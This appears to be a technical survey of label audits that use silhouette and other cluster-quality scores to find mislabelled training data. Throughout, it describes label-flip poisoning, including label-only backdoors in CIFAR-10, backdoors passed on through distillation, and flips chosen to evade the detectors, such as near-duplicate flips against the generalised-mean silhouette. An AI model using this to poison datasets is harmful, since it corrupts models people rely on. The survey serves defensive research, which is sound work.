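# Finding mislabelled training data with cluster-quality measures, and attacks on these detectors

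## Wrong labels, deliberate label flips and the idea of a label audit

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into spam and ordinary mail. It learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the class that a person or program has assigned to it. Almost any large collection of examples contains wrong labels. A label audit checks the training labels before training starts. One family of audits uses geometry. It treats the labels as a division of the data into groups and looks for examples that fit poorly in their group. An attacker can use the same geometry to decide which labels to falsify.

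### How labels go wrong

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) list human error, ambiguous data and automated labelling among the sources of wrong labels. For example, an annotator who earns a few cents per image may hurry, a photograph may show both a dog and a cat when the form allows only one answer, or a crude rule may mark every message containing "free" as spam. Automated labelling also includes pseudo-labels, where an earlier model's predictions become the labels for a new one. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) points out that the earlier model may be systematically biased on part of the data and wrong there more than half the time.

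The error rate varies widely with the task. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined 275 items from one dataset and 100 from another, both of which pair English sentences with logical formulas, and found annotation errors in about 42% of each sample. Without these errors, the measured accuracy of leading language models was 11 to 23 percentage points higher. Writing a formula leaves more room for error than naming an animal, but image labels can also be unreliable. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that 47% of the images it studied from one part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark had a wrong label. However, it studied only images that models get wrong, and the estimate relies on a single human annotator. In ObjectNet, another image source, the labels come from how the photographers set up the shots, so some labels judged wrong may be for objects that nobody could recognise in the image.

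Researchers classify wrong labels by what the chance of an error depends on. In random noise, the mildest case, it depends on nothing, as when a clerk mistypes one label in fifty regardless of the picture. Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped with probability η, which is below one half. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with the recorded label when it errs and the label is right, or when it is right and the label has flipped, so the total disagreement rate is η + (1 − 2η)e. With η at 20%, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, and Diochnos uses this property to explain why learning survives random noise. But the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to three, so telling the two classifiers apart takes more data.

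Class-dependent noise mostly confuses similar classes. A crowd worker who cannot tell big cats apart might label one leopard in ten as a cheetah but never label one as a zebra. Example-dependent noise also depends on the individual input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this most general form as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the recorded label ỹ given the input x and the true label y. For class-dependent noise, this reduces to P(ỹ | y). *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers example-dependent noise the better model of real annotation errors, so random flips alone are too easy a test for an audit.

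A deliberate label flip changes an example's label from the right class to a wrong one without altering the example, as when a dishonest worker picks out fifty photographs of trucks and marks them as deer. Diochnos distinguishes such poisoning from noise because the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and works within a budget fixed in advance. The choice of examples matters a great deal. If an adversary can falsify each label only with a fixed probability, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can in principle cope even when that probability is almost one half, given enough data. But an adversary who chooses the examples can concentrate the flips in one region. If that region holds 6% of the data, flipping slightly more than half its labels changes a little over 3% of all labels. The false label then has the majority there, and a learner flexible enough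 to treat the region separately will learn the wrong answer for it. More data drawn and corrupted in the same way does not help.

### Who can flip labels, and what for

Many people who can change a dataset's labels cannot change the data itself. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, start with crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers label images for a small fee. Honest workers make many mistakes, so a colluding group's deliberate wrong labels are harder to spot. An insider at an annotation company, or an intruder who takes over the annotation software, can change more labels. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, add third-party data vendors as an entry point.

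The labeller can also be a model. In knowledge distillation, a student model trains on the predictions of a teacher model, so whoever controls the teacher controls the labels. Jha and colleagues report that labels designed for the purpose can pass a backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces an answer of the attacker's choice) from teacher to student. People used to regard distillation as fairly safe, and the backdoor did not carry over when the labels were the teacher's ordinary predictions for clean images. In that test, the teacher responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time and the student 0.2% of the time.

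How much damage an attacker can do depends on the flip budget (the number or share of labels the attacker can change) and on how that budget is spread over the data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) expresses the overall share as the fraction of the data whose labels the attacker handles, multiplied by the fraction of those labels the attacker may flip. An attacker who handles 10% of the labels and flips half of them changes 5% of the total, as does one who handles half and flips a tenth. The second attacker can do more damage, presumably because they have more examples to choose from. In the paper's experiments, flipping only 5% of labels could cut accuracy or destabilise training. However, the attacker in these experiments watches the model as it trains and picks new flips every round, which is far more than a crowd worker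 could do.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks on availability from attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the model worse for everyone, perhaps to harm a competitor's product. An integrity attack leaves the model mostly working but causes particular errors that the attacker wants. These may be errors on a few chosen inputs or on one group, for instance when a fraud detector passes one kind of transaction. The attacker may instead want a backdoor, so that the model recognises ordinary trucks correctly but classifies any truck image with a certain faint pattern as a deer.

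An attacker who controls only the training labels can plant a backdoor. Jha and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and left every training image clean. The backdoor worked on 99.4% of triggered test images. Inspecting the training images for tampering would not have revealed the attack. NIST's later description of backdoor poisoning does not cover this case, because it follows the usual method of placing the pattern on training samples as well as on test inputs.

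### Reading the labels as clusters

Geometric methods for finding bad labels describe each example with numbers called features, such as a fruit's weight or a pixel's brightness. An example's features make it a point in a feature space, and the distance between two points approximates how different the two examples are. For photographs, the features usually come from a neural network, since raw pixel values are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

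A cluster is a group of points that lie close together and apart from the rest. Clustering algorithms search for such groups without any labels. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The user has to choose k beforehand. *Parameter Free Clustering with Cluster Catch Digraphs (Technical Report)* (2019) describes a common way to choose it, which is to run k-means for several values of k and keep the division with the highest average silhouette score. The silhouette is a cluster-quality measure, a score for how compact and well separated the groups are, or for how well one point fits its own group.

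Cluster-quality measures are designed to grade the output of clustering algorithms. Boeva, Kohstall and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Cluster Validation Indices for Detecting Label Noise*, applied them to labelled data instead. The labels already divide the data into groups, so no clustering algorithm is needed. One can measure how well each point fits the group given by its label, and suspect that those that fit badly are mislabelled.

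Suppose a grocer's dataset holds three grapes weighing 5, 6 and 7 grams, three plums weighing 60, 65 and 70 grams, and an 8-gram fruit labelled "plum". That fruit differs in weight from the other plums by an average of 57 grams, and from the grapes by an average of 2 grams. Its label is probably wrong, but it could also be a tiny, unripe plum, and we can't tell which from the weights alone. Boeva and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity by saying that their method looks for mislabelled examples "or class outliers", meaning members of a class that are unlike the rest of it.

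All of this assumes that examples of a class lie closer to each other than to examples of other classes. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) call this cluster-label matching in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* and describe two ways it can fail. A class can split into separate clusters, as may happen when buses and cars are both labelled "vehicle". If cars dominate the class, a correctly labelled bus lies far from most of its own group, and an audit may raise a false alarm. Classes can also overlap, as leopards and cheetahs do. A leopard labelled "cheetah" then sits among cheetahs, and the audit misses it. Annotators are also most likely to confuse these animals, so honest mistakes tend to occur where the assumption is weakest. A good classifier doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Jeon and colleagues observe that a classifier can draw a line between two adjacent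 classes that together form one cluster.

A weaker version of the assumption concerns only near neighbours. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, define a dataset as having (k, δ) label clusterability if, for every example, the example and its k nearest neighbours all share one true class with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, that means at least a 95% chance that all eleven share a true class. The slack δ allows for inputs whose true class is uncertain and for features that place unlike examples close together. The condition is harder to meet as k grows, so *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) requires only two neighbours. The buses meet this condition easily, since a bus's nearest neighbours are mostly other buses with the same label, but the leopards are still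 a problem.

### The parts of a label audit

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, break a label audit into three parts that a defender can choose independently: a feature space, a score for each label, and a rule for acting on the scores. The features might come from a frozen encoder, that is, a pretrained model that is never trained on the labels under audit. The score might be the share of an example's 20 nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own. The rule might flag every example that scores above a fixed cut-off, the N most suspicious examples overall, or the most suspicious few per cent of each class.

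After flagging an example, the defender can delete it, correct its label, or, with some training methods, keep the input and discard only the label. Deletion is the crudest option, but Pickler and colleagues note that it can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often harm training more than the deleted data would have helped it.

Dey and Islam assume a defender who has no trusted subset of labels and doesn't know which classes are under attack, or whether an attack has taken place. The defender also has to group the examples by the suspect labels. A few scattered errors barely shift the centre of a class with thousands of members, but a block of flips into one class moves its centre towards the flipped examples, which makes them seem to fit the class better.

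### Measuring how well an audit works

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags. If 1,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong and an audit flags 2,000, of which 1,200 are wrong, its precision is 60% and its recall 80%. Zhu and colleagues show why both measures must be calculated for the wrong labels rather than the clean ones. If 20% of labels are wrong and a detector reports no errors, its F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) is 0.89 for recognising clean labels and 0 for finding wrong ones.

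Precision and recall depend on the cut-off, while AUROC and AUPRC measure the quality of the whole ranking of scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives roughly the share of wrong labels, which is 0.03 in the example above. When errors are rare, false alarms lower AUPRC much more than AUROC. For example, a cut-off that catches 90% of the 1,500 wrong labels and flags just 5% of the right ones flags 1,350 wrong labels and 2,425 right ones, for a precision of 36%.

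A high value of either area does not guarantee a safe model, so two further metrics are measured on the classifier trained on the data left after the audit. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on correctly labelled test data without triggers. Attack success rate, for a backdoor, is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. This rate is above zero even without a backdoor, because a normal model makes some of the same mistakes. With entirely clean labels, Dey and Islam measured 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. A rate of 6% after an audit is therefore no evidence of a surviving backdoor for dogs and cats, but it is sixty times the ordinary error for trucks and deer.

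## Scoring each label with the silhouette

In the grocer's dataset, the 8-gram fruit labelled "plum" differs from the other plums by an average of 57 grams and from the grapes by 2. The silhouette score turns such a pair of averages into one number between −1 and 1. Let a be a point's mean distance to the other members of its own group. Then take its mean distance to each of the other groups in turn, and let b be the smallest of these. The score is

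s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the odd plum, s = (2 − 57)/57, or about −0.96. A score near 1 means a point is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 means it is about equally far from its own group and the nearest other one, and a score near −1 means it sits among the members of another group. The score depends only on the ratio of a to b, since s equals 1 − a/b when a is smaller and b/a − 1 when a is larger. The units therefore don't matter, and weighing the fruit in ounces would give the same scores.

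### The original purpose

*Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987) proposed the score as a check on clustering algorithms. An algorithm such as k-means returns k groups even when the data contain no real groups, and a long table of distances doesn't show whether the groups are real. Rousseeuw drew a chart that gives each object a row of asterisks whose length shows its score. A compact, well-separated group appears as a wide block.

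Rousseeuw's main example came from Belgian political science students, who rated how different twelve countries were from each other on a scale from 1 to 9. With two groups, the algorithm put India with China, Cuba, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. India scored −0.04 there and would have scored +0.04 in the other group, so it belonged clearly to neither. The average score across countries was 0.28 for two groups and 0.33 for three, the highest for any number of groups, so three was the best choice. Rousseeuw also mentioned that moving an object with a negative score to its nearest other group could improve a clustering. The same rule can be used to correct labels, by changing the label of an example with a negative score to that of the nearest other class.

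### Given labels in place of clusters

When the given labels define the groups, the formula stays the same, but negative scores become harder to interpret. A clustering algorithm builds its groups from the distances, so few points end up closer to another group, and Rousseeuw found only a few slightly negative scores in the 1987 examples. Annotators don't look at distances, so their classes can overlap or have awkward shapes, and negative scores can be common even if every label is right.

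Researchers in several fields already compute the silhouette on given labels, but usually to evaluate the features rather than the labels. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) uses it to measure how well two-dimensional maps of a dataset separate the known classes. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for representations of sound, does the same for classes of recordings and calls this a "supervised" use of the score. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, describe the same practice in biology, where the labels are cell types.

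In all three cases, the researchers assume the labels are correct and attribute a low score to the features. An auditor uses the same calculation to find wrong labels, which means trusting the features instead. A low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the features or the label is at fault.

### One flip among nine points

Suppose nine points lie on a line, with class A = {0, 1, 2, 3, 5} and class B = {7, 8, 9, 10}. Point 3 lies 3, 2, 1 and 2 units from the rest of A, so a = 2. It lies 4, 5, 6 and 7 units from the points in B, so b = 5.5 and s = 3.5/5.5 = 0.636. Point 5 is also in its correct class, but its mean distance to each class is 3.5, so it scores 0.

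Now suppose an annotator mistakenly assigns point 3 to B. The scores change as follows.

| Point | True class | Score with correct labels | Score with 3 labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.676 | 0.640 |
| 1 | A | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| 2 | A | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| 3 | A | 0.636 | −0.636 |
| 5 | A | 0 | −0.200 |
| 7 | B | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 8 | B | 0.770 | 0.625 |
| 9 | B | 0.804 | 0.643 |
| 10 | B | 0.744 | 0.594 |

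The flipped point has the lowest score, as it should. But point 5 now looks mislabelled too, although its label is unchanged. Point 3 was its nearest neighbour in A and now counts as a member of B. As a result, point 5's mean distance to the rest of A rises from 3.5 to 4, and its mean distance to B falls from 3.5 to 3.2. Its new score is (3.2 − 4)/4 = −0.2.

An audit that flags every negative score would flag both points, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Moving both to the other class would correct one label but make the other wrong. It would be safer to correct only the lowest-scoring label and then recompute the scores. Once point 3 is back in A, point 5's score returns to 0.

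Flipping the label of point 5 is even harder to detect. The classes become {0, 1, 2, 3} and {5, 7, 8, 9, 10}, a mirror image of the original (replace each x by 10 − x). Point 5 still scores 0, and the average over all nine points is still 0.63. Someone who has only the distances can't tell which version contains the wrong label.

### Why a flip reverses the sign

With two classes, flipping a point's label changes its score from s to exactly −s, which is why 0.636 became −0.636. Let a be the point's mean distance to the rest of its own class, and b its mean distance to the other class. If an annotator flips the label, the point joins the other class, whose existing members lie at mean distance b, and the class it left lies at mean distance a. The flip therefore swaps a and b, which reverses the sign of the score. Rousseeuw noted this rule for two clusters, and India's −0.04 and +0.04 are an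 example of it. The rule assumes that all other labels stay the same and that the point was not alone in its class.

With more than two classes, a mislabelled example's score depends on which wrong label it has. Suppose a photograph of a leopard lies at a mean distance of 2 from the other leopards, 4 from the cheetahs and 8 from the zebras. With the correct label, its score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. With the label "cheetah", its own group is at distance 4 and the nearest other group, the leopards, is at distance 2, so the score is (2 − 4)/4 = −0.5. With the label "zebra", its own group is at distance 8 and the leopards are still the nearest other group, so the score is (2 − 8)/8 = −0.75.

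The same reasoning works for any well-placed point, meaning one with a ≤ b. Flipping its label to the nearest other class changes its score from s to −s, which equals a/b − 1. Flipping it to a class at a greater distance f gives a lower score, a/f − 1, so mislabelled points are easier to find when the wrong class is farther away.

The silhouette therefore can't reliably separate wrong labels from correct ones when scores are near zero. A point that scores 0.05 with its correct label scores −0.05 after a flip to the nearest rival class, but many correct labels near a class border also score −0.05. An audit that flags scores below −0.1 misses every such flip of a point that originally scored between 0 and 0.1. If a point has a negative score under its correct label, the flip raises the score and makes the wrong label look correct. With two classes, for example, −0.2 becomes +0.2.

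How well the silhouette detects a wrong label depends on the data. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) uses bursts of noise from KAGRA, a Japanese gravitational-wave detector, that people had sorted into seven classes. The average silhouette on these labels was close to zero for all three methods in the study, even where a method's clusters agreed well with the labels. In a dataset like this, switching a typical example's label to the nearest other class would barely change its score.

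### What many flips do

Take two classes of equal size, and let α be a point's mean distance to the true members of its own class and β its mean distance to the true members of the other. With perfect labels, a = α and b = β. Now suppose that a share ε of the labels in each group is wrong and that these errors are random. Each group is then a mixture, and for a correctly labelled point

a = (1 − ε)α + εβ

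b = (1 − ε)β + εα

Subtracting the first line from the second gives b − a = (1 − 2ε)(β − α), so the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. Random noise shrinks the measured difference between two classifiers by the same factor.

In a large dataset, a correctly labelled point with α = 2 and β = 5.5, the distances of point 3 in the small example, scores 0.64 if all labels are correct, 0.54 if 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, 0.44 at 20% and 0.17 at 40%. At 50% it scores 0 because the two groups have become identical mixtures. A wrongly labelled point at the same place gets the same scores with a minus sign. The score falls a little more slowly than the gap because the denominator shrinks too.

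A fixed cut-off can miss errors when many labels are wrong. A rule that flags scores below −0.5 catches the flipped point when it is the only error in the dataset (−0.64), but misses it when a fifth of the labels are wrong (−0.44). The order of the scores is less affected. In very large classes with random errors, all scores move towards zero without changing order, so a rule that flags the lowest few per cent still works. In small classes, chance decides which neighbours are mislabelled. The resulting variation in scores doesn't shrink along with the gap between correctly labelled and mislabelled points, so the order can change.

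If the two groups contain different shares of wrong labels, ε₁ and ε₂, the factor is 1 − ε₁ − ε₂. These shares are measured within each labelled group, so a deliberate attack can make one of them much larger than the overall share of flipped labels. Dey and Islam counted where the flips land when the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues targets dogs and cats in CIFAR-10. The attack flips 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%, and changes 1,499 of them to "cat". There are 5,000 real cats, so about 23% of the images labelled "cat" show something else. If the flips were random, the gap between dogs and cats would shrink to about 0.77 of its original size. The attack doesn't choose its flips at random, so this is only a rough guide.

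### The cost of comparing every pair

Computing the silhouette requires the distance between every pair of points, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as much work. A dataset of 50,000 images requires 1.25 billion distances, and the lung atlas of 584,944 cells that Rautenstrauch and Ohler analysed requires about 171 billion.

The usual shortcut is to compute the score on a random sample. The *silhouette_score* function in scikit-learn, a Python library, has an option for this, which works well enough for an average over the whole dataset. It doesn't help an auditor, who needs a score for every label. The *silhouette_samples* function in the same library returns the individual scores.

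A more useful shortcut for an audit is to keep every point but compare it with only a sample of each class. With 100 images from each of ten classes, 50,000 images need 50 million distances, 25 times fewer than before. If distances within a class typically vary by a third of their mean, an average over 100 of them has a sampling error of about 3%, which can shift the score by up to about 0.05. An error of that size can change the sign of a score near zero, but it doesn't matter for a label that scores −0.6.

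Some distances allow an exact shortcut. Many auditors, Dey and Islam among them, scale each list of features to length 1 and compare two lists by their dot product, called cosine similarity. The distance is then 1 minus the dot product. A point's average dot product with the members of a class equals its dot product with the average of that class, so ten dot products per image replace 50,000. For the point's own class, the average must leave out the point itself. The shortcut is not exact for ordinary straight-line distances, because the average distance to a class differs from the distance to its centre. Rousseeuw suggested using centres there too, to save work, but that gives a different score.

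### Unequal classes and the choice of average

An auditor may also want one number for the whole dataset, for example to compare two versions of the labels. The obvious choice is the micro-average, the mean over all points, which scikit-learn computes. The macro-average instead takes the mean within each class and then averages those means, so a class with 100 members counts as much as one with 5,000.

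The two averages can differ greatly. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, generated four groups of 100 points, two of which overlapped. Both averages were 0.623. They then added 5,000 points to a group far from the others. The micro-average rose by 41%, although the two groups overlapped as much as before, while the macro-average stayed about the same. When they instead added the points to a group close to its neighbours, the micro-average fell.

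*Silhouette Aggregation* (Vardakas, Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) reports a related experiment that is more worrying for label errors. They generated twelve groups of 100 points and gave random labels to every point outside one compact group in the middle. Both averages fell from 0.74 to −0.20, as they should. But as they added correctly labelled points to the compact group, the micro-average rose. Once that group had more than about 5,000 points, the micro-average was higher than for the perfect labelling, even though the other eleven groups were still labelled at random. The macro-average stayed at −0.20. A defender who watches only the micro-average could miss that the labels of every small class are completely corrupted.

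Uniform random sampling can undo the advantage of the macro-average, because the sample may contain few or no points from a small class. In the dataset with the huge central group, Vardakas and colleagues often could not compute a score, because every sampled point came from that group. They recommend drawing the same number of points from each group.

An individual label's score doesn't depend on either average. The formula doesn't favour large classes, because a and b are means. But small classes are easier to contaminate. Fifty wrong labels make up about 1% of a class with 5,000 correct members and a third of a class with 100.

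### Many dimensions

If all points are equally far from each other, a equals b and every score is 0, however the points are grouped. Rousseeuw gave this as the extreme case of data with no cluster structure. In data with many features, the distances can be nearly equal even when the classes are real.

Suppose the centres of two classes lie 4 units apart along one feature, and within each class every feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. With one useless feature added, a typical score is about 0.6. With 999 useless features, the mean squared distance between two points is 2,000 within a class and 2,016 between classes. The distances are then about 44.7 and 44.9, so a typical score is only 0.004.

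Useless features may still leave the order of the scores unchanged, because they add almost the same amount to a and to b. With 5,000 points per class these additions largely cancel, but with only 50 the chance differences between the class averages are nearly as large as the real gap, and the ranking becomes unreliable. Defenders with large classes can therefore still rank labels when there are many features, but a cut-off taken from a dataset with few features is meaningless.

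In real datasets, more features don't always mean a lower silhouette. Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran k-means on several datasets and reported the average silhouette of the clusters it found. The average was 0.46 for iris flowers with 4 features and 0.13 for handwritten digits with 64, but 0.27 for gas-sensor readings with 128. Features that repeat each other's information, as those from neighbouring sensors may, lower the silhouette less than independent noise does.

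### Elongated classes

Because a is the average distance to all the other points in the class, the silhouette gives higher scores to compact, roughly round groups. A point at one end of a long, thin class is far from most of its own class and may be closer, on average, to a different one.

Lengyel and Botta‐Dukát (2019), in *Silhouette width using generalized mean*, tested the silhouette on artificial sets of 100 points with known groups. When two long groups lay side by side with a clear space between them, 15% of the points had negative scores. When a ring surrounded a compact group, every point on the ring had a negative score. If the ring's radius is R, a point on it is on average 4R/π (about 1.27R) from the rest of the ring but only about R from the group in the middle, so its score is about −0.21. Treating every negative score as an error would therefore wrongly flag 50 of the 100 labels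 in this set, although according to scikit-learn's documentation negative values generally indicate a wrong assignment.

The same problem arises when one class consists of several separate clusters, such as the buses and cars that share the label "vehicle".

Lengyel and Botta‐Dukát replace the ordinary mean in a and b with a generalised mean, which raises each distance to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the usual silhouette. Lower values of p give more weight to nearby points, and as p approaches minus infinity only the nearest member of each class counts. With p below 1, the false alarms in the two long groups disappeared, and in the limit they disappeared from the ring as well.

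The repair can make the labelling of two heavily overlapping groups look excellent if every point has a close partner with the same label. When the researchers built two such groups, only 6% of the repaired scores were negative in the limit, whereas the ordinary silhouette gave negative scores to roughly half the points. An attacker could exploit this by flipping the labels of two near-duplicate photographs, since each would then have a very close neighbour with the same wrong label.

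The choice of p has a smaller effect on real data, but it still matters. For 150 irises of three species, described by two flower measurements, the share of negative scores ranged from 8.7% at negative values of p to 20% at the other extreme. The data contained no planted errors, and these false alarms were all in the two species that resemble each other. Every flower of the well-separated third species, *Iris setosa*, scored above zero.

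Irregular shapes also make the average silhouette a doubtful guide for choosing features. Rautenstrauch and Ohler constructed very different arrangements of labelled cells with identical average scores. In real bone marrow data, the average was almost the same whether or not researchers had partly removed the technical differences between laboratories. They advise researchers to stop using the unadjusted silhouette for such comparisons. They studied averages over whole datasets, so their results don't show how often an individual label gets a misleading score.

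### Classes with one member

If a point is alone in its class, there are no other points in the class from which to compute a. Rousseeuw set its score to 0, a choice he called arbitrary but the most neutral. However, this score can be misleading in an audit. If an annotator types "trcuk" once, the typo creates a class with one member, and the obviously wrong label scores 0, higher than many correct labels near a border. Flips can also create such classes. If a rare disease has two examples and an attacker relabels one, the other scores 0 however typical it is. A defender should list very small classes and check them by hand.

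### Evidence that it finds wrong labels

Few experiments have directly tested the silhouette as a label-error detector, and there seems to be no published one that deliberately flips some labels in a dataset, ranks all the labels by the silhouette alone, and reports precision and recall. The case for it rests mostly on the derivations above and on tests of related methods.

The closest study is by Boeva and colleagues, who computed the silhouette on the given labels of ten public datasets and removed up to 10% of the training examples. However, they always combined it with two other cluster-quality measures, and judged the result by the accuracy of classifiers trained on the remaining data. They didn't add any label errors themselves, so one can't tell how many of the removed labels were wrong or which measure found them. They also illustrate the method with a made-up drawing of three outliers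 in two classes, where the silhouette detects only one outlier.

*CTRL* (2022) uses the silhouette in a label-error detector, but applies it to clusters the method finds rather than the labelled classes. It groups examples by their training losses, which measure how badly a model fits each label as training proceeds, and uses the silhouette to help choose between possible groupings. The silhouette did not always select the best grouping, so the method multiplies it by a second score based on training accuracy.

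Rousseeuw later helped design a silhouette for labelled data that needs no distances. *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2021) computes it from the probabilities that a trained classifier assigns to each class. Let p be the probability of the given label and q the highest probability of any other class. The score is (p − q)/(p + q), which again runs from −1 to 1. If a classifier gives an image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.1 for cat and 0.8 for frog, the score is −0.7/0.9, or −0.78. Relabelling the image as a frog reverses the sign here too, as long as the classifier stays the same.

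Raymaekers and Rousseeuw applied this to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 94% of them correctly. Among the images labelled "cat", the one with the most negative score was plainly a frog. But a negative score here means only that the classifier scores another class higher, so about 600 images had one. Many of those they inspected were unusual pictures with correct labels, such as seaplanes on water that the network classified as ships. They concluded that odd images caused more of the network's errors than wrong labels did. To pick out the frog, they also used a measure of how far each image lay from the rest of its class.

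The same method was of little use on the training images, because the network had learned to reproduce every given label and would have reproduced any wrong ones too. To audit training data with this method, a defender has to score each label with a classifier that did not train on it, for instance by splitting the data into ten parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other nine. Those nine parts may also contain wrong labels. The distance-based silhouette avoids this training step if the features come from a frozen encoder, but it still compares each point with groups defined by the suspect labels, as the 1 − 2ε result shows.

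## Other cluster-quality measures and how to combine them

The silhouette averages a point's distances to all members of a class, so distant points in an elongated class count as much as nearby ones. Other measures use only the nearest neighbours, the gaps between a point and the rest of its class, or the class centres. All these measures fail in different cases, so one may detect a wrong label that another misses.

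### Disagreement among neighbours

Neighbourhood disagreement is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own. If 17 of the 20 images most similar to an image labelled "cat" have other labels, that image's score is 0.85. Dey and Islam note that the idea comes from an old rule called edited nearest neighbours. The measure works well on the ring, whose points mostly neighbour other ring points, and on the buses labelled "vehicle".

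Random errors also do less harm to the cut-off. In a two-class dataset with 20% of labels wrong at random, a correctly labelled point well inside its class disagrees with about 4 of its 20 neighbours, and a mislabelled one with about 16. A cut-off of one half separates them, whereas silhouette scores move towards zero as the share of wrong labels rises. With 20% of labels wrong, fewer than one in 1,000 of these correctly labelled points disagrees with more than half of its neighbours by chance, but with 40% wrong, about one in eight does.

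Zhu and colleagues warn about such sampling errors when the features are poor, because the true class may then be only slightly more common among the neighbours than a wrong one. Instead of a fixed cut-off, they use a vote, and flag a label if it differs from the most common label among the neighbours. With many classes, the two rules can give different results. If an image labelled "leopard" has 9 leopards, 6 cheetahs and 5 lions as neighbours, 55% of them disagree with its label, so a 50% cut-off would flag it, but the vote would not because "leopard" is the most common label.

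The score is also coarse, since with 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values. When Dey and Islam scored 50,000 images after the truck-to-deer attack, 396 had the maximum score of 1, and their software ordered these by position in the file. A defender with time to inspect only 100 of the 396 would see an arbitrary selection.

Connectivity, which Boeva and colleagues used, gives more weight to closer neighbours. If a point's j-th nearest neighbour has a different label, the point receives a penalty of 1/j. With ten neighbours, the highest possible total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. A point whose nearest neighbour is the only one with a different label has a connectivity of 1 and a neighbourhood disagreement of 10%. If only the five farthest neighbours have different labels, connectivity is lower, at about 0.65, although neighbourhood disagreement is 50%.

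The weighting leaves fewer ties, since ten neighbours can produce 832 different totals rather than 11. But points whose neighbours all disagree still tie at 2.93, and a defender looks at those first. Also, if two photographs are almost identical and one has a wrong label, the weighting gives the correctly labelled one a full penalty of 1.

### Gaps between a point and its class

*How Many Clusters* (Baya and Granitto, 2013) introduced the intracluster average gap (IC-av), a measure for clusters of any shape. The measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the points in a dataset with the smallest total length. It defines the distance between two points as the length of the longest link on the only path between them in the tree.

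For a point i in a class with n members, the score is

IC-av(i) = (1/n) Σ d²

where d is the longest link on the path from i to a member of its class, and the sum covers all members. A high score is suspicious.

In one example, 50 evenly spaced points lie on a ring of radius 1 around a compact group of radius 0.3. Every ring point has a negative silhouette. But neighbouring ring points are only 0.126 apart, so short steps connect the whole ring, and each ring point has an IC-av of about 0.015. If an annotator labels one of the inner points "ring", the path from it to the ring must cross a gap of 0.7. Its IC-av is 0.48, while the values for the true ring points rise only to about 0.025.

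IC-av also picks out isolated points, which the neighbour-based scores can miss. An isolated point has a connectivity of 0 as long as its nearest neighbours share its label, however far away they are. Boeva and colleagues motivate their method with a drawing in which the silhouette, connectivity and IC-av each find a different one of the three outliers. But an isolated point may be an unusual example with the right label.

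IC-av is weaker where classes touch. If there is no gap between the leopards and the cheetahs, short links connect a leopard labelled "cheetah" to the real cheetahs, so the leopard gets a low score despite the wrong label. IC-av also depends on the scale of the distances, so a sparse class has higher scores than a dense one even when all its labels are right.

Schlake and Beecks (2025), in *Arbitrary Shaped Clustering Validation on the Test Bench*, used IC-av and ten other measures to choose the best of many clusterings of artificial data. IC-av did well with two or three clusters but not with more, and it had trouble as the number of features grew towards 20. It did much better on small datasets than on large ones and, unexpectedly, better when clusters overlapped. The test graded whole clusterings and used only three datasets per setting, so it is weak evidence about individual labels.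 Still, the results for dataset size, number of clusters and number of features are all unfavourable for an audit of 50,000 photographs in ten classes, with hundreds of features each.

### Distance to the class centres

The centroid margin is how much closer a point lies to another class's centre than to the centre of its labelled class. Dey and Islam compute it with cosine similarity. They take the point's highest similarity to any class centre and subtract its similarity to the centre of its labelled class. The margin is 0 if the labelled class's centre is the most similar, which was true of about 92% of images in the two attacks they examined. Nearly all of the other 4,000 or so images had different scores, so ties were not a problem where they mattered.

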